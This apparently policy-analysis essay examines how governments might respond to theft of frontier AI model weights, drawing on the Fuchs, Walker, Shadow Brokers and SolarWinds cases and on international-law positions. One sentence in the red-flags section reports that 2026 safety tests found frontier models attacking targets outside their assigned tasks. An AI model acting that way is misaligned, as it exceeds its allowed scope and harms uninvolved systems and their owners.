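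*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple model of how long a state would wait for an AI system comparable to a frontier model. A capable state could build one, steal one, distil one, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign company to publish one. Each route has an expected number of successes a year, and if the routes are independent these rates add up. Commey's baseline total for such a state is 0.95 a year, which makes the average wait 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05 years. If theft accounts for 0.25 of that 0.95, perfect security at the companies would cut the rate to 0.70 and lengthen the average wait to 1.43 years, a delay of about four and a half months. The baseline is illustrative and the share given to theft is invented, so only the pattern matters. A state whose only route was theft, at the same rate of 0.25, would wait four years on average, and perfect security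 would shut it out altogether.

States with no strong AI laboratory of their own depend most on the access that others provide, and one source of it, openly released weights, may be narrowing. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, published a policy to that effect in December 2026. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek will compare each new model with its rivals in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. If a model trails the best open ones, DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks. A model that matches the best open ones but trails the best closed ones needs further assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the leading closed systems in any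 of the four areas, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model under this policy, and says it still values open weights. But if other Chinese companies adopted similar rules, open models would stop just short of the frontier, at least in the dangerous areas. A government without its own laboratory could then no longer count on a free substitute for the best models, and would be more tempted to steal weights, which might well be Chinese.

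### When the claim would be true

On this evidence, the lag was too short and too many substitutes were on their way for a theft in late 2026 to have been decisive, unless the thief used the few months before they arrived to do something with lasting effects, such as planting hidden access in a rival's power grid.

One theft could most clearly shift the balance of power if AI research were automated. If holding the best model set the pace of all further progress, and the thief had enough processors to use it for research, one theft at the right moment could decide whether the leader ever pulled away. A theft would also be more likely to shift the balance if rivals were much further behind the leader, particularly if developers had blocked distillation and stopped publishing strong models.

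Governments may act on the belief that one theft would shift the balance of power even if it is not yet true. Sacks's remark that every month counts came from inside the White House, whose AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing as a plan to automate AI research and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Officials in Beijing can read the filing too, and it gives them a reason to think the weights are very valuable.

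Yet the same people have not always acted as if a lead of a few months would settle everything. In January 2026 the United States approved the sale to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, and Sacks had pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the chips, to protect China's own chip industry. Each government gave up a possible advantage in AI for other interests, which suggests that neither had fully accepted that such a lead would be decisive.

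Leaders' beliefs would matter most in the days after a theft, when they would have to respond without knowing how much they had lost, and very few people could tell them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's speed-up, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret that evidence. A president who asked whether the stolen model could start a loop would have to rely largely on the company it was stolen from for an answer.

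## How were the most damaging past thefts of secrets answered?

Governments have lost secrets at least as valuable as a frontier model, and none is publicly known to have answered with force. They jailed the spies they caught, expelled diplomats, repaired their own security and, more recently, imposed financial sanctions. Four cases are worth examining closely because each had at least one, though not all, of the properties claimed for weights: immediate use, decisive value, and use as a tool for attack.

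### The atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project as part of a British team. In August 1944 he reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, where he specialised in implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. In an implosion bomb, ordinary explosives packed around a ball of plutonium go off together and squeeze it until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, which made it one of the project's hardest problems. *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, credits Fuchs with many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first bombs. He gave technical details to Harry Gold, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, in New York and Santa Fe.

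The Soviet Union could not use this information at once, because its own scientists still had to make the explosives, build the reactors and produce the plutonium. Its first test came in August 1949, about four years after Fuchs handed over the design. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had pressed for the bomb project, said that the spies saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to an interview in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had some reason to play down the spies' part. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, and the scientists angrily published the secret record to defend their own work. The record showed that stolen information had helped them avoid wrong approaches but left many questions for them to solve.

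*Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years. If so, the first Soviet atomic test would otherwise have come between February 1950 and August 1951. American intelligence had predicted in 1946 that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, so even without Fuchs it would probably have had one near the early end of that range.

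Whether the time saved made the theft decisive depends on the period considered. *Catching Fuchs* argues that six months to two years seems insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. But North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, with Stalin's approval, ten months after the first Soviet test. If that test had come in 1951, Stalin would have had to decide whether to approve the invasion while only the United States had the bomb, and he might have decided differently.

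China's models trail American ones by roughly six and a half months, so stealing an American model today might save China about as much time as Fuchs saved the Soviets. But a stolen model would fall behind the frontier within months, while a bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1951.

The Americans and British discovered Fuchs at about the time of the Soviet test, too late to prevent it. In a project named Venona, American codebreakers eventually read parts of more than 2,900 Soviet telegrams from the 1940s, according to CIA's *Venona*. A wartime message from New York to Moscow pointed to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* explains that he escaped the death penalty because the Soviet Union had been Britain's ally when he spied for it.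 He served nine years and moved to East Germany. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had belonged to the same Soviet espionage effort, in 1953.

Britain and the United States punished the spies but imposed no comparable public penalty on the Soviet Union for the theft. The largest American response was to build a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on it to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open how far the case influenced that order but says it definitely influenced Truman's second directive on the weapon. Fuchs had also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb, so Washington had reason to fear that the Soviet Union was already working on one.

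### The Navy's cipher keys

The spy ring run by John Walker, a US Navy radioman, gave the Soviet Union something it could use almost immediately. Walker walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and offered to spy for money. (*Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official American counterintelligence history, dates this to late 1968. The historian John Prados, in USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), says that Walker and the two KGB officers who handled his recruitment all gave the earlier date.)

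The Navy scrambled its radio messages with cipher machines, and Walker sold the key lists, which gave the machines' settings. One document he brought to the embassy held the next month's settings for the KL-47. In early January 1968 he supplied settings for the newer KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo, with a KW-7 on board, and the KGB quickly sent experts to the port where the ship was held. Like a file of model weights, a key list is only a set of numbers, but it works at once for anyone who has the right machine.

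Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, told the Americans that the Walker ring's material let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. According to *Decade of the Spy*, he also said a senior KGB official thought the information would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war. Smith (1997), a US Navy captain, agrees about the danger in *Ultra and the Walker Case*. He compares the ring with Ultra, the British operation that read German naval messages during the Second World War and let the Allies route convoys around submarines. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, still did not know about Ultra when the war ended.

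The Walker ring's peacetime value to the Soviets is less certain. Smith thinks many messages were probably months old by the time the Soviets read them, so they were of little use for tracking ships from day to day. He thinks the messages did more serious damage by teaching the Soviet Navy about its own inferiority and about the next American weapons. Walker claimed that he supplied mostly old key lists and that the KGB advised him to avoid future ones. Prados doubts that many people believe him, and the document Walker sold on his first visit was a list of future settings. The keys could have been decisive if war had broken out while the ring was supplying current ones.

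The Navy did not discover the ring for about 17 years. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, had noticed from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have, but he had no proof. Soviet ships kept appearing in the right place to watch American exercises, and investigators usually blamed careless talk. The Navy also had a reason not to suspect its ciphers, because replacing them worldwide would have been enormously expensive. A company that suspected its weights had been stolen would be tempted to explain away the evidence for similar reasons.

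Walker's former wife finally reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no further action, and the bureau took none until a supervisor happened to review the report. Agents arrested Walker on 20 May 1985. He and his brother Arthur received life sentences. His son Michael got 25 years, and Jerry Whitworth, a friend who had supplied many of the later documents, got 365 years and a fine of $410,000.

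This time the American government also acted against the Soviet presence in the United States. In a radio address on 29 June, President Reagan called for fewer Soviet-bloc spies in the country (*Reagan Signals Rebirth of Counterspying*). A National Security Council paper in the Reagan Library set out a plan to end the imbalance between Soviet officials in the United States and American officials in the Soviet Union by July 1988. Most of the other changes were domestic. An official told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the spy cases of 1985 had created enough support to begin counterintelligence reforms after years of debate.

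Reagan still met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva that November. In another radio address (Reagan Library, 1985), he contrasted nuclear war, which "must never be fought", with the struggle against spies, "which we do wage every day". He spoke of spying as a permanent contest to win, although the Soviet Union had just spent years reading the Navy's messages.

Boris Solomatin, who ran the KGB's Washington station when Walker first appeared, later argued that the ring had helped to prevent nuclear war by showing Moscow what the Americans really intended. Both he and Walker had an obvious interest in this defence. The argument fits Walker's case better than it would fit a theft of weights.

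Once the Navy knew about the ring, it could change its keys and equipment to keep its messages from being read any longer. An AI company cannot do the same, because replacing its own weights does not affect the thief's copy.

### The NSA's hacking tools

The closest precedent for stolen weights began in August 2016, when an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a sample of hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team of hackers that most experts identify with the National Security Agency (NSA). By April 2017 the group had published a large collection, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take control of a computer across a network without the user doing anything.

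Other people used the leaked NSA tools within weeks. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, spread worldwide using one of them, EternalBlue. NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, followed in June and also used leaked tools. Each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Microsoft had issued fixes in March, but many organisations had not installed them.

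The stolen tools resembled weights in that the owner kept a copy, the thief could use them at once, and they were designed for offensive work. Unlike weights, they lost most of their value as people updated their computers. They also did not change the balance of power between countries, despite all the damage they did.

The American government acted against states that had used the stolen tools destructively, but took no public action against any state for stealing them. No government has been publicly held responsible for the theft, and the Shadow Brokers' identity remains unknown, though many experts suspected Russia. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and charged and sanctioned a North Korean programmer in 2018. It joined Britain in blaming the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, imposed sanctions the next month, and charged six Russian officers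 in 2020.

This matches Hayden's distinction between spying and how a state uses what it steals. But Washington's silence is weaker evidence of toleration than it looks, because it could equally reflect ignorance or embarrassment. Washington may not have known who took the tools, and accusing anyone publicly would have meant admitting that the tools were its own.

In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that a hacking group of that name had begun using Equation Group tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group's earliest known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It then used the tools in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, apparently to steal information. Symantec does not name the country behind Buckeye, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers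 Leak* says other researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

Buckeye may not have stolen the tools. Symantec could not establish how the group got them. It thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured possibly during an Equation Group attack, and found less evidence that Buckeye took them from a poorly secured server or got them from an insider. Buckeye's version also differed from the one the Shadow Brokers published. It used an additional Windows flaw, which Microsoft did not fix until March 2019.

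If Symantec's preferred explanation is correct, Buckeye rebuilt the American hackers' tools from attacks that used them. Nobody could rebuild a model's weights this way, because the model would stay on its owner's processors while it carried out attacks. Buckeye's method is more like distillation than weight theft.

The United States charged three alleged members of Buckeye in November 2017, but over the hacking of companies, not the NSA's tools. No public penalty for reusing the tools followed Symantec's report, perhaps partly because it would have been awkward to complain that the target of an attack had copied the tools used against it.

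### SolarWinds

In December 2020 Americans learned that hackers had got into their government through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software organisations use to manage their networks. The hackers had inserted malicious code into Orion's updates, which gave them access to customers that installed one. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), this allowed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. Nine federal agencies were among the victims, and the hackers had been inside for months.

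Several politicians spoke of war. Dick Durbin, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, called the hack "virtually a declaration of war by Russia on the United States". He said the next day that he was not calling for "all-out war", according to Navy Times' *No. 2 Senate Democrat* (2020). Marco Rubio wanted retaliation beyond sanctions. The Hill's *Lawmakers ask whether massive hack amounted to act of war* reports that Mitt Romney compared the hack to Russian bombers flying undetected over the whole country. Thomas Bossert, Trump's former homeland security adviser, wrote that "all elements of national power" should be considered.

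Lawyers mostly rejected the claim that the SolarWinds hack was an act of war. Legal experts told Insurance Journal's *Suspected Russian Hack of U.S. Government* (2020) that it would not count as one under international law. The NSA and FBI classed it as intelligence gathering. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued that the United States had "no principled basis to complain" because it also breaks into foreign government networks on a huge scale. Brookings' *The danger in calling the SolarWinds breach an 'act of war'* warned that confusing espionage with war was risky.

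The Biden administration took a middle course on 15 April 2021. It publicly named the SVR, sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported Russian intelligence's hacking, and expelled ten Russian officials. It also barred American financial institutions from buying new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state after 14 June. Officials put the market at about $185 billion, a quarter of it held by foreigners, and expected the ban to raise Russia's borrowing costs. But American investors could still buy the bonds from other holders. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the sanctions "relatively limited".

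The package was also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of it was due to SolarWinds. The clearest responses to the hack were naming the SVR and sanctioning the six companies. Officials added that some of their response would "remain unseen".

During the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the SolarWinds hack deserved punishment when the United States and its allies also carry out cyber espionage. An official cited the scale of the intrusion, how quickly a hacker can turn from spying to damaging a network, and the cost of cleanup for the mostly private victims. By this reasoning, spying could deserve a penalty because of how it was done, even before anyone had used the access to cause damage.

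These reasons apply unevenly to weight theft. The scale argument is weak, since a thief could take a model by breaking into one company and might leave everything else untouched. The cost argument is stronger, because the victim would be a private company that had spent heavily on the model. The speed argument applies differently, because the SVR could have damaged networks it was already inside, whereas a thief with a model could quickly begin attacking networks anywhere but would first have to get into each one. An administration that wanted to punish weight theft could adapt this reasoning fairly easily, though it would have to explain why the danger came from the stolen file and not from the intrusion.

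The administration kept to the lowest of the three grades, harsher but lawful penalties. Eichensehr (2022), in *Not Illegal*, notes that the United States did not accuse Russia of breaking international law, and argues that Russia probably had not broken it. Washington called its response "resolute but proportionate" and invited Vladimir Putin to a summit, which took place in Geneva in June 2021. A Kremlin spokesman called any sanctions illegal and promised to reciprocate, according to FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021).

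### The cases compared

| Case | Usable at once? | Decisive? | Tool for attack? | When the victim found out | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | No, it took about four years | Possibly, by ending the American monopoly sooner | A design for a weapon, which still had to be built | Around the first Soviet test | Prison and executions for spies; faster work on the hydrogen bomb |
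| Navy cipher keys | Yes, with the right machine | Possibly, but only in a war | No, though they could have guided attacks | After about 17 years | Long prison terms; plans to reduce the Soviet presence |
| NSA hacking tools | Yes | No | Yes | By the time the group published them | None against a state for the theft; charges and sanctions for later attacks |
| SolarWinds access | Yes | No | Potentially, inside the affected networks | After months | Sanctions and ten expulsions |
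| Frontier weights | Within days or weeks | Probably not in late 2026; possibly if AI automates research | Yes | Perhaps never | No confirmed case |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The table also leaves out industrial secrets, which the United States has treated as a separate category since 2015, when it obtained a pledge from China not to steal them for commercial gain.

### How much the precedents prove

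The theft of atomic secrets is the hardest case for the view that the value of weights alone would justify force. Few secrets have been worth more, and the theft helped a hostile power build a weapon that could destroy American cities, yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union over it. Someone who favours a tougher response to weight theft can reply that Fuchs handed over a design, while weights are closer to a finished bomb that the thief can copy for free. That distinction is fair, but it makes the argument depend on weights being valuable, ready to use and free to copy all at once, and no government has faced that combination.

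A theft with all three properties would not necessarily provoke a stronger response than any theft so far. The stolen tools could be used immediately and for attack, yet their theft drew no public penalty, whereas SolarWinds, which looked less like the loss of a weapon, drew sanctions. The response depended as much on whether the victim could name the thief as on what was taken.

These cases are also limited as evidence because the thefts were discovered late. By the time the Americans identified Fuchs, the Soviet Union had its bomb or was about to test it, and punishing Moscow would not have taken it away. The Soviets had held Walker's keys for 17 years. None of these governments discovered a theft of this importance early enough to stop the thief from benefiting. A company might notice the copying of a model's weights within hours, before the thief had run the model. The victim's government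 would then have a reason to act quickly that Truman and Reagan never had, so their restraint is weak evidence of what it would do.

Fear of nuclear war could also explain the restraint, apart from any tolerance of spying. It is certainly enough to explain why Reagan did not attack the Soviet Union over cipher keys. It works less well for early 1950, when the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first, though the Soviet army in Europe was also a powerful deterrent. In every case where the public knows which state was responsible, that state was a great military power that nobody would have attacked lightly. The same fear would apply if China or Russia stole weights, so a prediction that the victim would not use force holds under either explanation. The precedents would give much less reason to expect restraint if the thief were a weaker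 state without nuclear weapons.

Nuclear danger does not explain why earlier victims held back from sanctions, which carry far less risk. Comparing 1950 with 2021 suggests that the United States has become more willing to penalise a foreign government for spying, as well as jail the spies. But in 1950 it had little trade with the Soviet Union to threaten, and by 2021 it was using financial sanctions against Russia for many other reasons. It had also imposed no sanctions on China over the personnel records taken a few years earlier.

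The sample is also small and skewed. The United States was the main victim each time, and the thefts became known because somebody confessed, informed, published the stolen material or broke a code. The sample would miss thefts that nobody noticed and thefts that the victim detected and answered in secret. It also covers only public responses, and the officials who announced the 2021 sanctions acknowledged that not all of their response was public.

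## Does international law treat the theft of weights as more than spying?

Governments disagree on whether stealing weights would break international law. The African Union, speaking for 55 states, supports a rule that would forbid it, and France probably does too. Most other Western governments would raise a legal objection only if the thief had also damaged something. The United States, whose companies hold most of the weights worth stealing, has avoided taking a position, and it punished Russia for SolarWinds without calling the hack unlawful. Governments disagree much less about whether the theft would count as force. Under the tests they usually apply, copying a file is not an armed attack.

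### Why spying itself is lawful

Lawyers usually start from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but the method a state uses might be. A spy who shut down a hospital to copy its records would break the law by shutting it down, even if the purpose was espionage. A minority of the experts instead thought that espionage can excuse some otherwise unlawful acts, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited centre in Estonia that hosted them.

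Much of international law is custom, meaning rules that arise because states consistently behave in a certain way and believe the law requires it. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's top lawyer, argued that spying is lawful because no treaty bans it and states do it too often for a custom against it to exist.

Private companies own the weights, so stealing them would also be economic espionage. In 2015 the G20 countries declared that no state should steal trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage, and the United States and China made a similar promise to each other. Most lawyers do not think these promises have become binding customary law. A state that gave a stolen model to its own AI companies would clearly break the promises, but one that gave it only to a military hacking unit could argue that it had not stolen the model for commercial advantage.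 The company would also have trouble suing, because lawyers disagree about whether world trade rules protect trade secrets from foreign spies, and it is unclear whether a domestic court would hear the case.

### Three views of a break-in

Spying is not unlawful in itself, so the legal argument is mostly about the break-in. Suppose a foreign intelligence officer breaks into an American company's servers from abroad, copies the weights, sends them home through hacked computers in a third country, and leaves everything running as before.

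On the strictest view, the officer violates American sovereignty by gaining access to the computers, even before copying anything. CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* reproduces the clearest statement of this view, which holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does. The third country could complain too, because the officer also broke into computers there. France seems to agree. Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that France considers whether an intruder has penetrated a system, as most computer-emergency teams do when they assess a breach. France then chooses its response according to the gravity of each case.

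Austria has come closest to addressing a theft of weights. In a 2024 paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, it said that spying on a state's territory, including "industrial cyber espionage against corporations", may violate that state's sovereignty. Its only worked example of espionage is a foreign ministry that has to shut down its whole system after discovering spies in it, so the violation could come from the shutdown rather than the spying. Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* nevertheless places Austria near the African Union, because a company performs no government function and industrial spying need not damage anything. It also points out that Austria gives no reason for treating a chip maker's network differently from any other.

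A second group of states, which includes Japan and most Western governments, accepts that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, but only if it causes physical damage, stops something from working, or interferes with a function of government. In the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), Japan gives the example of an operation that damages or disables critical infrastructure such as hospitals. Copying weights has none of these effects. The company's model still answers its customers, and the company is not part of the government. The Tallinn experts could not agree about operations that affect only data, but copying does not even alter the data.

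The theft might still meet this test if the company discovered the intrusion and took its servers offline for days to search them. A government could then argue, as Austria does about its foreign ministry, that the intruder caused the shutdown. But this would make the legality of the theft depend on how the victim reacted. A thief whom nobody noticed would have done nothing unlawful, and a company could make the theft unlawful by shutting down more than it needed to. Although that result is strange, a government looking for a legal complaint might well use the argument.

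Britain doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide, such as its foreign policy or elections. Stealing weights does not force anyone to change a policy, so on the British view it would be lawful, at least until the thief tried to use the weights for blackmail.

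The American position is less clear. In its 2021 contribution to the UN compendium, the United States said that remote operations on computers in another state are not unlawful in themselves, and that this is clearest when they have trivial effects or none. It added that some could violate international law "in certain circumstances", but did not say which. An American lawyer could therefore argue that losing a frontier model is far from trivial. The thief's lawyers would cite Ney's 2020 speech, which said that international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory.

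Supporters of the strict view think it is gaining acceptance. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the African Union's statement makes the Tallinn approach very difficult to sustain, and Kurosaki also expects custom to move in this direction. But custom depends on what states do as well as what they declare, and many of the states that condemn spying also do it. Just Security notes that most published national positions do not address espionage, and Canada, New Zealand and the United States have argued that pure espionage is not wrongful. China has declared that no state should engage in cyber espionage against another, so if it stole American weights, it would be breaking a rule that it endorses but the United States does not.

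### Why it would not be a use of force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force and permits self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments treat only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. They judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical operation. In a UN compendium, Australia asks whether an operation could reasonably be expected to kill or injure people, or to cause serious or extensive damage to objects or critical infrastructure. Austria calls a cyber operation an armed attack only if it causes significant death or injury, or substantial material damage.

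Copying weights injures nobody and damages nothing, so it is not a use of force and therefore not an armed attack, which has a higher threshold. The size of the financial loss makes no difference under these definitions. If the thief later used the model to black out a city, governments would judge the blackout separately, by its effects. Austria says an operation that severely damaged a power station and cut off electricity for hours would be a use of force.

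A government that wanted to treat the theft as grounds for force could still build a serious argument from what Austria and Australia have said. Austria accepts that an operation can be a use of force without physical effects. Australia considers indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect. It also holds that a state may act in self-defence before an attack if the attacker is clearly committed to launching one and the victim would lose its last opportunity for effective defence by waiting. Suppose that a hostile state steals a model that can break into power grids without human help, and that for a few hours its only copy is in one known data centre. Once the thief has spread copies around the country, the victim could not be sure of destroying them all in a strike. It could claim that those hours were its last opportunity to defend itself effectively.

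This argument is weakest on whether the attacker has committed to an attack. A theft shows that a state wants a capability, and states constantly acquire weapons without anyone treating the acquisition as an attack. The victim would need separate evidence that the thief was about to attack, and that evidence would justify the strike almost on its own. The victim also has ways to protect itself without force. The United States says states should consider whether cyber defences short of force would be enough, and the owner of the stolen model could use it to find and fix the flaws the thief was likely to exploit. The African Union is more sceptical, calling the right to strike first controversial and stressing that the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

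### What the victim could lawfully do

A state can always use retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or stopping trade that no treaty obliges it to continue, without showing that the theft was unlawful. All the harsher penalties in the lowest of the three grades are therefore available whichever view of sovereignty is right.

A victim may take countermeasures only if the theft broke international law and the victim can attribute it to a state. The United States says that a victim may judge the evidence for itself and need not publish it, while the African Union puts the burden of proof on the accuser. Countermeasures must also be proportionate and may not involve force. They must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, so the victim normally has to demand that the offender stop before taking them. A warning would defeat that purpose here by giving the thief time to make more copies,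 but the United States and Austria make an exception for urgent cases.

It is harder to say when countermeasures would have to end. On the American account, they must stop soon after the wrongful act does, and an unlawful break-in ends when the intruder leaves the network. Japan's statement allows countermeasures to obtain reparation as well as to make the offender stop, so the victim could demand that the thief delete the weights and continue countermeasures until it did. But nobody outside the thief's government could confirm that every copy was gone, so the two sides might never agree that the countermeasures should end.

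Governments that take the strict view do not necessarily offer the victim more help. Kurosaki writes that the strict rule lets a state take countermeasures against any unauthorised access, but the African Union has expressly reserved its position on whether countermeasures are lawful in cyberspace. It also says a state may not enforce the law on another's territory in response to unlawful cyber activity, even if the enforcement does no harm there. On this view, an American operation to erase the stolen copy in a foreign data centre would probably be unlawful, even though the theft was also unlawful.

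If the theft was lawful, a victim that wanted to break its own obligations in response could try pleading necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act done to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Japan accepts the plea in cyberspace if the victim meets the usual conditions. Kurosaki calls it narrow and contested. The victim would struggle to show that the peril was imminent if nobody had yet used the stolen model. Self-defence would permit force, but only against an armed attack that was under way or, in some governments' view, imminent. The response would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the victim would have to report it to the UN Security Council.

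### Kurosaki's paradox

Kurosaki's July 2026 essay uses this uncertainty to criticize American policy. The United States treats its leading models as national security assets. It briefly put export controls on weights, and its AI plan calls for protecting American AI from theft. Yet it has avoided endorsing the legal rule that would make a break-in wrongful in itself, because that rule would also restrict the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. That choice would leave it without a clear basis for countermeasures after a theft, and Kurosaki thinks Britain has the same problem more severely.

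He calls weights "that capability itself", but the owner keeps a working copy, which weakens both his legal argument and his description of the loss. If theft deprived the owner of a working model, it would fall under the effects-based rule that most Western governments already accept. The legal gap exists only because the owner's copy still works, so the victim loses only exclusive possession, as victims of espionage always have.

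The claim that the thief gains a capability is much stronger, but the usual tests concern harm on the victim's territory, not the thief's gain. Kurosaki has a better argument for anyone who finds the effects test too demanding and the strict rule too broad. He cites the legal scholar Chircop, who would require only that the harm be more than trivial. Export controls on weights are at least evidence that a government does not consider their loss trivial, though that evidence has been weaker since Washington withdrew its controls in May 2025.

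The United States may also need countermeasures less than Kurosaki suggests. Ney said that customary international law does not generally prohibit cyber operations in another state's territory if they fall short of force and coercive intervention. He linked this to the Pentagon's policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. By that reasoning, American hackers could enter the foreign data centre and try to erase the stolen weights without proving that the theft was unlawful, provided that the operation was not itself coercive. The United States would need to justify the operation as a countermeasure only if it involved something that the United States itself considers unlawful, such as breaking a treaty.

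Without a rule against the theft, the United States would still be at a disadvantage with its allies. Kurosaki notes that each ally could impose its own sanctions, but they could not jointly declare that the theft had broken international law, and he thinks any collective response beyond retorsion would need such a finding. Many allies would also object if American hackers broke into a data centre relying on Ney's argument, because they accept a sovereignty rule that he did not. A rule against the theft would mainly help the United States persuade other governments that its response was justified.

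### The seven red flags

Some operations may deserve a firm response even if their legality is unclear. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the German think tank Interface, proposes seven "red flags" for identifying such operations in peacetime, based on interviews, a survey and a workshop with practitioners and researchers. It accepts that states largely tolerate political espionage, and its flags mostly concern physical effects, interference in politics and preparation for later attacks.

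| Red flag | Would copying weights raise it? |
|---|---|
| Physical harm, injury or death | No |
| Widespread psychological harm | Unlikely, because the theft would probably be secret and not meant to frighten the public |
| Intervention in domestic politics | No, unless the thief used the model to interfere in an election, for example |
| Physical disruption or destruction | No |
| Prepositioning for civilian disruption | Not by itself, but planting access in a power grid with the model's help would |
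| Preparing the military battleground | Probably not, unless the thief also planted tools for sabotage in military systems |
| Lacking or losing operational control | Possibly, depending on who stole the weights and how they guarded the copy |

Stealing weights probably would not raise the sixth flag, preparing the military battleground, even if the model can attack networks. Interface says that intrusions at defence contractors and research institutes usually serve to gather intelligence, even when the loss is significant, and an AI company belongs in that group. The case would be different if the intruder left behind code that could wipe the company's network or tamper with a military model, because Interface treats such code as evidence of hostile intent.

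The seventh flag, loss of control, is the most likely to apply. Interface is concerned about governments that let contractors hack without supervision, and about attack tools that escape and end up with criminals. A state that stole weights through a loosely managed contractor, or stored them where others could steal them again, would take these risks. Running the model could create another risk, since the 2026 safety tests found frontier models attacking targets outside their assigned tasks. Interface already warns operators against using AI-generated code they do not fully understand.

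Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, doubts that the people who plan cyber operations care about norms, especially norms written by a German think tank. But he thinks governments do care about political costs and retaliation, and that the warnings about loosely controlled contractors could influence policymakers because no government wants a contractor to cause a crisis by accident. If he is right, a government might be more willing to promise to guard stolen weights carefully than to promise not to steal them.

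### What a stricter rule would cost

The African Union's rule would make the theft of weights unlawful only by making much ordinary spying unlawful too. Each time the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, secretly entered a foreign government's network, it would violate that country's sovereignty, and the target could claim a right to countermeasures. The rule would also threaten Japan's new policy of entering foreign systems to neutralise attacks. The African Union wants this effect. It argues that tolerating harmless intrusions favours the few states able to carry them out, and most of its members are more often targets than intruders.

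In practice, how much the rule restricted a state would depend on how seriously the state took it. China and Russia both endorse sovereignty in cyberspace, yet other governments often accuse them of violating it, and they generally deny the hacking. Kurosaki points out that denial does not weaken the rule, because under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, a customary rule weakens when states claim a right to break it. The United States could in theory also deny its hacking. But Ney said that his department applied its view of the law when it reviewed military cyber operations, so a stricter view could stop some before they began. The rule would most restrict governments whose lawyers can block operations.

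France's example suggests that a state with substantial intelligence services can maintain a strict position, partly because it decides case by case how serious each violation is. The United States would be less restricted by a rule that covered only the weights of advanced models, much as the 2015 promises covered only theft for commercial advantage. It would give up little under such a rule as long as American companies held most of the closed models worth stealing. For the same reason, China would gain little by accepting the rule unless more Chinese companies began to keep their best weights secret.

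## What have governments done so far, and what red lines are proposed?

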